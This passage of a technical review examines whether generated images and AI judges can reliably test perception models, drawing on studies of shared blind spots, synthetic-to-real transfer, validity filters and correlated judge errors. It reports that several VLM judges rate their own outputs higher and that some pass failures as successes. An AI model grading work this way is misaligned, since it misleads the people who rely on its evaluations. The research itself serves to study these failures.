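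The same study fine-tuned eight pretrained networks for four image tasks and found that the choice of starting network affected all four in similar ways. Versions that started from VGG, an older network, had lower error rates on every task than versions that started from ResNet. This suggests that a weak starting network weakens all the models fine-tuned from it. It does not establish that those models inherit particular blind spots, because the study compared average error rates on different tasks, not errors on the same images.

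### Newer models

Many of these results concern models that developers have since replaced. If newer models make fewer errors, they have fewer to share. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026), which compares a decade of models that describe pictures, reports that errors in recognizing objects declined over time. It also reports that models built on large language models rarely left out relevant objects they had recognized.

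Text encoders have improved less clearly. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, searched about a million video frames with 190 written queries, then repeated the searches with slightly altered queries. An encoder built from Llama 3, a large language model, gave more stable results than most of the others and coped better with paraphrases, but it did poorly on queries cut down to keywords. Across the encoders, even adding a full stop could change which frames came first. This is a different fault from encoding two descriptions alike, but it affects the same component. Newer training methods reduced the instability but did not remove it.

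*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 235 tasks that are easy for people. The tasks came from students who were asked in October 2025 for questions that leading chatbots got wrong. Later models did much better than those of late 2025. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 66.9% of the questions about images correctly, and the best image generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, drew a correct picture for 54.8% of its prompts. No model scored above 60% at counting objects in images. These scores exaggerate how often the models fail in general, because the students chose tasks that earlier models had failed. They do suggest that VLMs and generators from competing companies still shared weaknesses in mid-2026.

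For a test that uses both a VLM and a generator, the most relevant question is whether the VLM fails to see the same things that the generator fails to draw. Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *AMVICC* using the MMVP questions. They put the original questions to 11 VLMs and turned them into prompts for three image generators. For example, a question about which way a dog is looking became a prompt for a dog looking to the right. People graded the images. The VLMs answered 40% to 84% of the pairs correctly, and the generators drew 35% to 83% correctly.

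| Average share of pairs correct | 11 VLMs | 3 image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 56% | 47% |
| Relative position | 52% | 50% |
| Orientation | 57% | 51% |
| Viewpoint | 58% | 78% |
| Written text | 67% | 38% |
| Color and appearance | 75% | 81% |

Counting, position and orientation were hard for both kinds of model. But the generators were far worse at writing text than the VLMs were at reading it, and they were better than the VLMs at viewpoint. Across all nine categories, the two sets of averages correlate at only about 0.33. This figure is very uncertain, because there were only three generators and some categories had fewer than ten pairs. These results give some support to the idea that a VLM can notice certain mistakes a generator makes, but less to the idea that it can check whether the generator drew the right number of pedestrians.

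The best recent evidence about individual images comes from *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang blurred the part of each image that a question was about and measured how much the answer probabilities of six open VLMs changed. On three sets of questions about what pictures show, the probabilities barely changed for 40% to 97% of the images, depending on the model and the set. Blurring also tended to have little effect on the same images across models. When Zhang ranked the images by how much blurring changed each model's probabilities, the rankings of two models correlated at 0.40 on average. The average was 0.51 for models from the same family and 0.37 for models from different families.

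The three families use different image encoders, so a shared encoder does not explain this overlap. The blurring is also detectable in the encoders' output. On 83 images where blurring had little effect on one model's answers, a simple classifier used that output to tell blurred from clear images 72% to 79% of the time, yet the models changed their first choice of word on only 2% to 11% of the images. The information is lost somewhere between the encoder and the answer, so choosing a VLM with a different encoder would not fix the problem. Zhang suggests that the overlap arises because the encoders learned from captioned images in similar ways, but similar training of the language models would explain the result equally well.

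A model that ignores an image does not always answer wrongly, since it can often guess from the rest of the scene. When one model was asked whether an object was present, its error rate was 10.5% on the fifth of images that affected its answers least, and it made no errors on the fifth that affected them most. On MMVP the relationship was reversed, with error rates of 15% and 25% respectively. However, Zhang shows six images on which three models from two families all gave wrong answers with more than 99% confidence. These are shared blind spots in the full sense, but we cannot tell from six hand-picked examples how common such cases are.

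Language models from different companies also make similar errors on text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Questions about what a picture shows do not have this problem, so the figures should not be applied to VLM judges.

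### Hard scenes or shared mistakes?

Forecasting is an extreme case of a general difficulty in measuring shared errors. Two models can fail together because they have something in common or because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Earlier researchers had found that such models agree much more often than their accuracies predict. Once Jo and colleagues allowed some questions to be harder than others, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

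Their second experiment shows why this isn't conclusive. The researchers could tell which questions were hard only by seeing which ones the models got wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it look hard, and the blind spot doesn't show up in the results. In a set of 40 very similar models that predicted people's incomes, the analysis found almost no excess agreement until the researchers added models of other kinds. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible definition of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

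Either cause hides failures, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies, but the tester needs to know which one is responsible when choosing a remedy. If the detector and the judge both miss the pedestrian with the mirror because they share an encoder, a judge with a different encoder may detect her. If the scene is hard for neural networks in general, another network will probably miss her too, and the tester needs a label from a person, provided the scene is easy for people.

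## What do generated images leave out, and do results on them carry over to real images?

A person can correct a judge's mistakes by labelling the images, but only the images that the generator makes. A generator leaves out some situations and may make others easier to recognize than they are in photographs. In either case, the perception model's failure rate will be lower on generated images than in use.

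Wiles and colleagues, who were looking for bugs in ImageNet classifiers, found such a difference for Persian cats, flies and crayfish. But some of the specific mistakes they found with generated images also occurred with photographs.

### A search for bugs in ImageNet classifiers

The search combined two existing models. Imagen, a text-to-image model from Google, made the pictures, and Flamingo, a captioning model from DeepMind, described those that the classifier got wrong. For flies, Imagen started from the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The program collected the pictures that the classifier mislabelled, and Flamingo described them in short sentences, such as that the fly is in focus or sits on a yellow flower. Imagen then made new pictures from each description. A description *z* pointed to a bug if it raised the failure rate:

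P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *z*, *y*) > P(*f*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *y*),

where *y* is the correct label and *f* the classifier. Finally, the program tried the sentences one at a time and dropped adjectives, to find a short description that still caused failures. The table compares the results with the failure rates on ImageNet's own test photographs.

| Animal | Generated, plain prompt | Phrase the search found | Generated, with the phrase | Real photographs |
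|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | "the background is green" | 0.64% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | "it is on a flower" | 4.11% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | "it is in a net" | 6.31% | 18% |

The search found bugs. Putting a fly on a flower made the classifier about 500 times as likely to call it a bee. But even the pictures generated from the phrases that caused the most trouble were easier for the classifier than ordinary photographs.

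The search can also miss a bug that a person would think of. When the researchers themselves asked for pictures of Persian cats walking in the snow, the classifier failed on 8.15% of them and called the cats snow leopards five times as often as with a green background. They cite this as a rare failure that random sampling is unlikely to find.

### Why were the real photographs harder?

Chance does not explain the gap between the failure rates on real and generated images, but the size of the gap is uncertain because ImageNet's usual test set has only 50 photographs per class. The classifier made 8 mistakes on real photographs of cats, 4 on flies and 9 on crayfish, which gives 95% confidence intervals of about 7% to 29%, 2% to 19% and 9% to 31% for the failure rates. The lower ends of these intervals are still about 65, 5 and 9 times the rates on generated images. If the classifier failed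 on only 0.48% of fly photographs, it would make four or more mistakes on 50 of them about once in 10,000 tries.

Wrong labels could explain more of it. Some ImageNet photographs are labeled incorrectly, and others show several objects but count only one as the answer. If the classifier made mistakes on photographs at the same rates as on generated images, it would make less than one mistake on all 150. Bad labels would therefore have to account for at least 20 of the 21 mistakes, or more than 13% of the photographs in these classes. That seems too many, although somebody would have to look at the 21 photographs to be sure.

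On generated images, Wiles and colleagues ignored near misses, such as a crayfish that the classifier calls a lobster. If they counted near misses on the photographs, the difference in scoring could also explain a substantial part of the gap, because animals are easiest to confuse with their close relatives.

Generator errors have the opposite effect. Imagen drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts. A classifier that correctly identifies the object in such an image appears to fail, so removing these images would lower the failure rates on generated images and widen the gap.

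The researchers' explanation, that the generator makes more typical pictures, fits their example of the falling lawnmower. The blue crayfish are the opposite case, because the generator makes them far too often. Their 9% share comes from 100 generated pictures, so the true share could be between about 4% and 16%. Even so, blue animals count hundreds of times more toward the failure rate on generated pictures than they would at their natural frequency.

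### Do the same failures appear elsewhere?

To check that the classifier's errors did not come from Imagen's quirks, Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly and crayfish tests with 30 images per prompt from two other generators. With DALL-E 2, mentioning a flower in the prompt raised the number of flies classified as bees from zero to nine, and mentioning a net raised the number of crayfish classified as chainlink fences from zero to four. Results with Stable Diffusion were similar.

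The direction of the effect carried over from one generator to another, but the failure rate did not. The classifier got 12 of 30 plain pictures of flies from DALL-E 2 wrong, a failure rate of 40%, compared with 0.48% on Imagen's. Even if several of the 12 mistakes were near misses, a tester using DALL-E 2 would estimate a very different failure rate for the same classifier than one using Imagen.

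The team also collected 30 photographs for each of four Google image searches. The number of flies mistaken for bees rose from zero to two when the search was for flies on flowers, and the number of crayfish mistaken for chainlink fences rose from zero to four when it was for crayfish in nets. If the flower and the net made no difference, there would be about a 1.4% chance of all six mistakes falling in those two groups. This is reasonable evidence that the bugs are real, but too little to estimate how common they are. ImageNet's test photographs produced none of these mistakes, but that doesn't settle the matter, because even a mistake that occurs 5% of the time can fail to appear in 50 photographs.

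A larger experiment showed that failures also carry over between classifiers. The researchers took captions from ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 real photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and generated up to 1,000 images from each caption. They kept 12,332 images on which a ResNet-50 failed. A second ResNet-50, trained in the same way from a different random starting point, failed on 78% of them. Models first trained on a larger collection of photographs still failed on 39% to 53%. Developers of other classifiers can therefore use these images to look for bugs in their own models.

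### Newer generators and a narrower range of pictures

Imagen dates from 2022, and later generators follow prompts more closely and make more realistic pictures. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) examined whether the newer generators also represent the world better. They used 13 open generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make 500 pictures each for 200 ImageNet classes, with little more than the class name as a prompt. They then trained a separate ResNet-50 on each generator's pictures and tested it on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs.

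| Source of the training images | Accuracy on new images from that generator | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 (2025) | 93.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The decline is uneven, but the classifier trained on the oldest generator's pictures did best on photographs. Across all 13 generators, accuracy on the generator's own pictures and accuracy on photographs have a correlation of about −0.45, so classifiers that scored higher on the first tended to score lower on the second.

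The researchers explain this with two measures that compare generated pictures with real ones. Coverage is the share of real photographs that have at least one similar generated picture. Density measures how heavily the generated pictures cluster around real ones. When prompted with class names, many generators had high density and low coverage, meaning they made many pictures of a few kinds. Newer generators often put the object in the center, in clear view, against a plain or blurred background.

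Coverage rose when the generators worked from more detailed prompts, which GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote by describing each real training photograph. The classifiers also did better on photographs. A tester can use the same method to make a generated test more varied, but it requires real photographs of the situations being tested, which the tester doesn't have for the rarest ones.

Detailed prompts did little to restore fine texture. Part of the loss occurs before generation, because latent diffusion models work on compressed images. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and rebuilt real photographs with Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder and decoder, then trained classifiers on the results. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 73.0% to 70.5%, but for classifiers given only the fine detail, it fell from 51.6% to 37.6%. A detector that relies on texture may therefore behave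 differently on generated images than on real ones, even if the generated images look perfect to a person.

All the classifiers in the table learned from generated images, whereas most perception models learn from photographs. The table still applies directly to some developers, such as Ren and colleagues at NVIDIA, who use generated driving videos for training. If a developer trained and tested a model with the same generator, the model could score 98% on the test and still get nine out of ten real images wrong.

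The reverse experiment is the relevant one for a model trained on photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs and found that it recognized generated pictures comparatively easily. Pictures from newer generators also tended to be easier to recognize. This fits the results for cats, flies and crayfish, and it suggests that replacing an old generator with a better one can make a test easier.

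### When does error on generated images indicate real error?

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, reached a more encouraging result. They first worked out when a classifier that does well on generated data must also do well on real data. Their proof concerns training, but one step of it applies equally to testing. Suppose that no kind of picture is more than *B* times as common in reality as it is among the generated images, and that the labels are correct in both. Then

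real failure rate ≤ *B* × failure rate on generated images.

If *B* is 10, a failure rate of 0.1% on generated images guarantees a rate of at most 1% on real images. For the Persian cats, the classifier gets 16% of the photographs and 0.11% of the generated images wrong, so *B* would have to be at least 145. If the generator never produces some kind of picture that occurs in reality, no finite *B* exists and there is no guarantee.

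A guarantee is still possible if neither the classifier's score nor the correct answer can change abruptly between similar images. A correct classification of a generated image then extends to real images close enough to it. The real failure rate can exceed the lowest achievable rate by at most the share of real images that are not close enough to any correctly classified generated image. To use this bound, the tester must know how abruptly the score and the correct answer can change, which is difficult to establish for a large network.

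Odunlami and colleagues recreated 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears to see how much real and generated images overlap. A VLM described each photograph, and three generators made a picture from every description. A fourth, slower generator made pictures from 1,000 of the descriptions. A network trained to tell the real photographs from the generated pictures was almost always right. This could mean that the generators leave out important kinds of picture, but the network may also have used faint traces of the generation process that do not matter for recognizing a bear.

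The team then deliberately built bad classifiers by training them on generated pictures with correct labels and photographs with reversed labels. In the most extreme results, the error rate was at most 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on photographs. No test that used only generated pictures would have revealed the problem. As the researchers point out, nobody would train a classifier this way by accident, so the experiment shows only that such a failure is possible.

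Ordinary training gave much better results. The researchers trained 90 networks of 14 types on generated images alone and compared their errors on generated and real images. For each generator, networks that made more errors on generated images also tended to make more on real ones. For Qwen-Image, error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in error on real images, the highest of the four generators.

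The earlier study found that a classifier trained on Qwen-Image's pictures classified only 9.9% of photographs correctly, but the two results are compatible. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared different generators using the same type of network, whereas Odunlami and colleagues compared different networks on the same generator's pictures. Their task was also easier, with eight categories instead of 200, and their prompts described real photographs.

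The correlation suggests that tests on generated images can help rank models. If one detector makes far more errors than another on the same generated images, it is probably worse on the road too. But the 90 networks varied widely in design and included simple types that nobody would use in a car, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. The correlation could be much weaker among a few well-developed detectors with similar accuracy. The networks also learned from generated images, so a study of models that learned from photographs could give a different result.

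To use the correlation to estimate a new model's failure rate on real images from its failure rate on generated ones, a tester would also need real error rates for several similar models on the same task, and would have to assume that the relationship holds for the new model. An overall correlation is also weak evidence about any one rare situation. Two detectors could have the expected error rates on both kinds of image and still both miss the pedestrian with the mirror.

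### Drawing rare combinations on request

If a plain prompt seldom produces the rare scenes, the tester can ask for them by name. Generators often fail at this because their training images pair each object with its usual attributes. They also do worse as a prompt asks for more things at once. *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested generators on prompts that combined an object with up to seven further requirements, such as a color, a number or a position. Success rates fell steeply, and several generators of the time got every detail right in fewer than 10% of pictures with four extra requirements. The paper traced this to LAION, a widely used collection of training images, few of whose captions combined so many concepts.

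Two methods from 2026 improve the results without further training. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, use a rare prompt, such as "a hairy octopus", together with its common counterpart, "an octopus". At each step, their method, CI-Diff, predicts the noise to remove for both prompts and adds the difference to the usual prediction:

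new prediction = usual prediction + *s* × (prediction for "a hairy octopus" − prediction for "an octopus").

The difference represents the hairiness, and a larger *s* makes the octopus hairier. If *s* is too large, it distorts the octopus's shape, so the method also takes the outline of an ordinary octopus from a reference picture and makes the new image follow it for most of the steps.

Lee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, also pair each rare prompt with a common one, such as "a hairy frog" with "a hairy animal". The generator alternates between the two, then uses only the rare prompt once its attention to the relevant words has settled. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, writes the common prompts.

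Both teams used RareBench, a set of prompts for unusual objects and combinations. CI-Diff raised Stable Diffusion 3.5's average score across the eight categories from 79 to 88 out of 100, and ADAPT raised Stable Diffusion 3.0's from 61.5 to 83.1. Language models gave these scores, and the grader for ADAPT was GPT-4o, which had also helped to write the prompts. The scores depend heavily on how the grading is done, since unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.0 scored 61.5 in the ADAPT study and about 74 in the CI-Diff study. Jiang and colleagues also asked people to rate the pictures, and the raters also preferred those made with CI-Diff.

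Both methods require the tester to know in advance what is rare about the scene. A tester who has thought of the pedestrian with the mirror can write a prompt for that scene and another for an ordinary pedestrian, but the methods cannot suggest a scene that nobody has thought of. They also don't estimate how often the scene occurs, so a tester who wants an overall failure rate must get that frequency from another source.

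Even a scene the tester can name may be hard for the generator to draw. In both studies, the lowest score after the improvement was for relations between objects, at about 75, and the mirror scene depends on the relative positions of the person, the mirror and the street. CI-Diff's outline could make this worse, because the outline of an ordinary pedestrian includes the torso, which the mirror is supposed to hide.

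### Generated data in place of scarce real data

Generated data can sometimes give a better estimate of a model's performance than the available real data. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with a method called 3S Testing, working mainly with tables in which each row describes a person, rather than with images. In one example, a test set contained only two people of a particular age and race, far too few to measure how well a model works for that group.

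3S Testing trains a generator on the real test set, including the correct answers. The generator then produces many new rows for a small group, and the tester measures the model's accuracy on them. To check these estimates, the researchers treated accuracy on a much larger, held-back set of real data as the truth. For small groups defined by two characteristics, the estimates from generated data were off by 11.9 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for estimates from the real test set alone.

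This may seem impossible, since the generator learned everything it knows from the same test set. But an estimate from a handful of people varies greatly with who happens to be included. For a model with accuracy *p*, the typical error from *n* people is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the true accuracy is 80%, an estimate from a real sample is typically off by about 13 points with 10 people, 5 points with 64 and 1.3 points with 1,000. A generator whose estimates are typically off by 5 points is therefore more accurate than a real sample of 10 people and less accurate than one of 1,000. The generator can outperform the small sample by learning how the characteristics relate to the answer across the whole dataset and applying those relationships to the small group.

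The method works only if the small group resembles the rest of the data in the ways that matter. For images, a comparable case might be trucks at night, if the test set has few of them but many trucks by day and many cars at night. The pedestrian with the mirror is much less suitable, because images of people and of mirrors don't show how a carried mirror hides a torso. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method can fail when there are only a handful of real examples, and also when there are many.

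They estimate the remaining uncertainty by training several generators and comparing the results. In their experiments, the resulting ranges contained the true accuracy more often than ranges based on the real test set alone. But the generators are trained on the same small dataset by the same method. If they all misrepresent the small group in the same way, their estimates will be similar and the range will be too narrow. An error of several points is also far too large for a tester who needs to show that a detector fails on fewer than one image in 10,000.

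### Does the model make the same dangerous mistakes?

A generated image can be useful without matching a photograph in every detail. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024) distinguishes four ways it can match a real image of the same scene. The first three are similar pixels, similar internal features in the model, and similar model outputs. The fourth, called safety-aware fidelity, requires only that the safety-relevant part of the output be the same. If a detector misses a distant car in the generated image but finds it in the photograph, the difference may not matter for emergency braking. If it misses a car directly ahead in only one of the two images, the generated image is not faithful in this sense.

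Similar pixels do not guarantee similar outputs, because small changes to an image can alter what a neural network detects. The researchers therefore adjust the generator for the detector under test. Using pairs of real and generated images of the same scenes, they change the generator's settings, or process its images further, until the detector makes the same safety-relevant mistakes on both. They tried this with four synthetic versions of KITTI, a collection of real driving images. In preliminary results, the adjustment reproduced more of the mistakes the detector makes on real images, and the best settings differed from those that made the images most similar in other ways.

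The definition is weak because a generated image counts as faithful if the detector gives the same safety-relevant output on at least one real image of the scene. If the detector misses the pedestrian with the mirror in nine photographs out of ten, a generator that draws only the version in which the detector finds the pedestrian still meets the definition, but a test with its images would never reveal the misses. The paired images used for the adjustment are a stricter check because each generated image has to match a particular photograph.

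Such pairs exist only for scenes that somebody has recorded. The tester would have to stage and photograph the mirror scene first, or assume that settings chosen for ordinary traffic also work there. The tester would also have to repeat the adjustment for each new version of the detector, because a new version may make different mistakes.

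## When does a learned judge miss the model's mistakes?

A faithful picture of the pedestrian with the mirror is no use if the judge gets it wrong. A judge can make three kinds of error. It can accept an unfair test, such as a blur in which nobody could recognize a pedestrian. It can discard a fair but unusual test. Or it can agree with the model's wrong answer, as when the detector misses the pedestrian and the judge does too.

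Accepting an unfair test usually causes a false alarm, which a person can remove from the log. Only the other two errors hide failures.

A judge with high average accuracy can still miss most of the model's errors. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 fair images are unusual, and the detector fails on 40% of those and 0.1% of the rest, for a total of 499 errors. A validator that discards every unusual image and keeps all the others is right on 99% of the images, but it removes 400 of the errors, or about 80%.

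Other summary scores can mislead too. In a pilot experiment, *VISOR* (Saurabh, Valle and colleagues, 2026) asked four open VLMs whether robot arms had completed their tasks. Half the videos showed failures, but all four models called every video a success. They still got a perfect score for recognizing successes and 0.667 on a common combined measure.

### Keeping only likely images

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa describe an influential way to discard unfair tests. Their four-step filter, later called DAIV, keeps only images that resemble the training data of the model under test.

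1. The tester trains a VAE on the same images as the model under test. For each pixel, the decoder gives a mean and a variance instead of a single value.
2. For a new image, the program draws a code from the encoder's output, decodes it, and calculates how probable the original image is under the resulting means and variances. This is the image's reconstruction probability.
3. The program does the same for the model's usual kind of image and for a second collection with unrelated content. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the second collection consists of pictures of clothing.
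4. The program tries many thresholds and picks the one that separates the two collections best. It then rejects every generated image whose reconstruction probability is below the threshold.

The same VAE can also guide the search for failures. The program changes an image step by step to increase

existing goal + *λ* × reconstruction probability,

where the existing goal rewards images that expose errors, and *λ* sets how much weight the program gives to likely images. This steers the search away from unusual images before the filter has to reject any.

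The main argument for filtering is that invalid images waste effort. Developers have to investigate each logged failure, and they may stop using a tool if they keep finding meaningless images. When Dola and colleagues applied the filter to the output of three existing test tools, it rejected 42% of the images on average. Invalid images can also make a test look more thorough than it is. Some testers measure the share of a network's neurons that their tests activate, and in one example, adding invalid images raised this share from 69% to 81%.

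Using the VAE in the search cut the average time to produce a valid test from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But "valid" here means that the VAE accepted the image, so this result cannot show whether the VAE was right.

The objection to this filter is that it tends to remove rare inputs, which a safety test exists partly to try. If it discards the pedestrian with the mirror, it removes a scene that the detector is also likely to get wrong, because the detector learned from the same images. The car will still have to deal with such scenes, and *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a self-driving car on a highway cannot pause its perception system while the images are unlike its training data.

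Dola and colleagues suggest a design that would partly answer this objection, in which the finished product runs the same filter in front of the network and reports an error whenever an image looks too unfamiliar. Testers could then leave such images out of the network's test, as long as they tested the filter separately on a broader range of inputs. This makes sense for a mail-sorting machine, which can set an unreadable envelope aside, but it helps a car only if the car has a safe response to the error.

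### When unfamiliar images look likely

The filter can also make the opposite mistake. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The models assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to the CIFAR-10 pictures.

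One model needed an average of 3.46 bits to encode each value in new CIFAR-10 pictures, a measure called bits per dimension, but only 2.39 for pictures of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a more likely image. VAEs showed the same pattern. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute it partly to the variance of the pixel values, so an image can be "likely" for reasons that have little to do with what it shows.

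Dola and colleagues knew of this problem and chose two training datasets that do not cause it, handwritten digits and house numbers. Their filter separated familiar from foreign images well on these datasets, wrongly rejecting only 0.3% of ordinary digits and 2.4% of ordinary house numbers. These figures are weak evidence of how the filter would handle road scenes, which are far more varied, or unusual but fair images.

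### Do people agree with the filters?

Riccio and Tonella compared two VAE validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, with the judgement of 220 crowdworkers. They used five generators and three tasks: handwritten digits, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. Two generators alter pixels directly, two use learned generative models, and one edits the outlines of digits. Each image was supposed to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza, but a classifier had labelled it as something else.

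Two people looked at each image and either chose a label or said that it did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images whose validity the two people disagreed on. On average, the validators accepted 84% of the generated images and matched the human judgments on 78%.

The validator's agreement rate was 78%, but a validator that accepted every image would have reached about 88% by the same method of averaging.

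| | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images people judged valid | 459 | 296 | 64 |
| Valid images DAIV discarded | 138 (30%) | 78 (26%) | 0 |
| Valid images SelfOracle discarded | 60 (13%) | 47 (16%) | 0 |
| Images people judged invalid | 19 | 70 | 6 |
| Invalid images DAIV accepted | 19 | 30 | 6 |
| Invalid images SelfOracle accepted | 19 | 41 | 6 |

For handwritten digits, both validators accepted every invalid image and discarded many valid ones. DAIV discarded 30% of the valid generated digits, about 100 times the rate that Dola and colleagues measured on ordinary digits. A tester who checks a validator only on ordinary images could therefore greatly underestimate how many valid generated images it will discard.

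Most of the discarded digits had backgrounds that were not completely black. The original digits all have black backgrounds, so the VAEs reconstructed the altered images badly, although people could still read the digits. For house numbers, the generator that edits outlines produced black-and-white digits, and both validators discarded all 46 that people judged valid. In both cases, the validators reacted to a harmless difference in appearance. A validator for road scenes might similarly reject an image with an unusual sky.

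The validators failed differently on ImageNet, where they accepted everything. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns enough small visual features to rebuild almost any image. It could even rebuild incoherent patchworks in which people recognized no real object.

The samples were small, especially for ImageNet, where each generator supplied only 20 images. The percentages also may not apply to other generators, because each image had to change a classifier's answer. Later validators may do better. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures of image quality and uses active learning, in which the program selects images for labelling as it learns. This approach significantly outperformed validators that used only a VAE or another single measure.

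A valid image can still have the wrong label. The generators are built on the assumption that a 5 still looks like a 5 after they change it, but on average only 38% of the valid house-number images still matched their original label. The validators accepted every house-number image from one generator, Sinvad, and people accepted 90%, but only 9% of the valid images still showed a 5.

If a generator has turned a 5 into a 1 and the classifier answers "1", the log records a failure although the classifier is right. A person can correct that record. But if the classifier still answers "5", its mistake passes the test because it matches the outdated label. How often this happens cannot be determined from Riccio and Tonella's data, because the generators kept only images on which the classifier's answer differed from the original label.

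### When the judge gives the same wrong answer

In that example, the label is wrong because the picture changed. A learned label oracle can also give a wrong label because it makes the same mistake as the model under test. The best measurements of such shared mistakes come from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two large sets of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349.

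In the first set, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. They agreed about 60% of the time. In the second set, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Kim and colleagues then treated one model's answers as the answer key and used them to grade the others. This changes a model's measured accuracy in two ways:

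measured accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

The first term adds undeserved passes, and the second adds false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, most of all those from the same provider or family. It underestimated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. They plot the size of the error for each pair of judge and model but don't give an average.

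A judge's measured accuracy is a poor guide to hidden failures. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge is right 80% of the time and that, when it and a model are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Model and judge both wrong | 15% | 8% |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 9% | 4.8% |
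| Model right, judge wrong | 5% | 12% |
| Measured accuracy | 64% | 82.8% |
| Share of the model's errors hidden | 22.5% | 48% |

The judge misses more than a fifth of the weaker model's errors, but that model's score is only four points too high. It misses nearly half of the stronger model's errors, yet that model's score is seven points too low.

Using a judge from another company helps only modestly. In the set of 71 models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. In the larger set, sharing a company added about 7 points and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more tempting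 than others.

All of this evidence comes from text, and it does not show how often a VLM and a pedestrian detector make the same mistake. Even among language models, not all judges favour their own family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

### VLM judges of images

No one appears to have run a direct equivalent of Kim and colleagues' experiment using a VLM's answers about images as the answer key for other vision models, but several studies from 2026 measure something close to it.

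Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, had 11 open VLMs answer questions about images and then grade their own and one another's answers. After the team adjusted for each model's ability and each judge's leniency, every VLM still favoured its own answers, by 2.6 percentage points on average and 12.9 for the smallest model. The judges did this even though they had the correct answers. A judge that has to work out the answer could be less reliable.

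The majority verdict of all 11 judges matched people's verdicts on 96.0% of 400 conversations, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. But a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges share.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs each caption 4,500 images and then score all 54,000 captions. To separate favouritism from quality, they averaged the scores each judge gave to each VLM's captions. They then rescaled these averages, first for each judge, to remove differences in generosity, and then for each caption writer, to remove differences in caption quality. All 12 VLMs still gave their own captions relatively high scores.

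In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described pieces of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most of the other judges gave this caption a lower score than usual, but Gemini gave it full marks. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later models that reused parts of its training data or components. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other, although they have different developers.

A weighted combination of five VLMs had much less bias and matched human ratings about as well as a single judge. But the measure of bias is relative, so a tester cannot use it to work out how many wrong captions a judge would accept. Koyama and colleagues also limit their conclusion to captioning.

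A judge's favouritism towards its own text matters most when the model under test is also a VLM, such as one that describes the road for a driving system. An ordinary detector returns boxes, which have no writing style for a judge to recognize. But the detector and the judge can still share a blind spot, like the three VLMs in Zhang's study that were confidently wrong about the same images.

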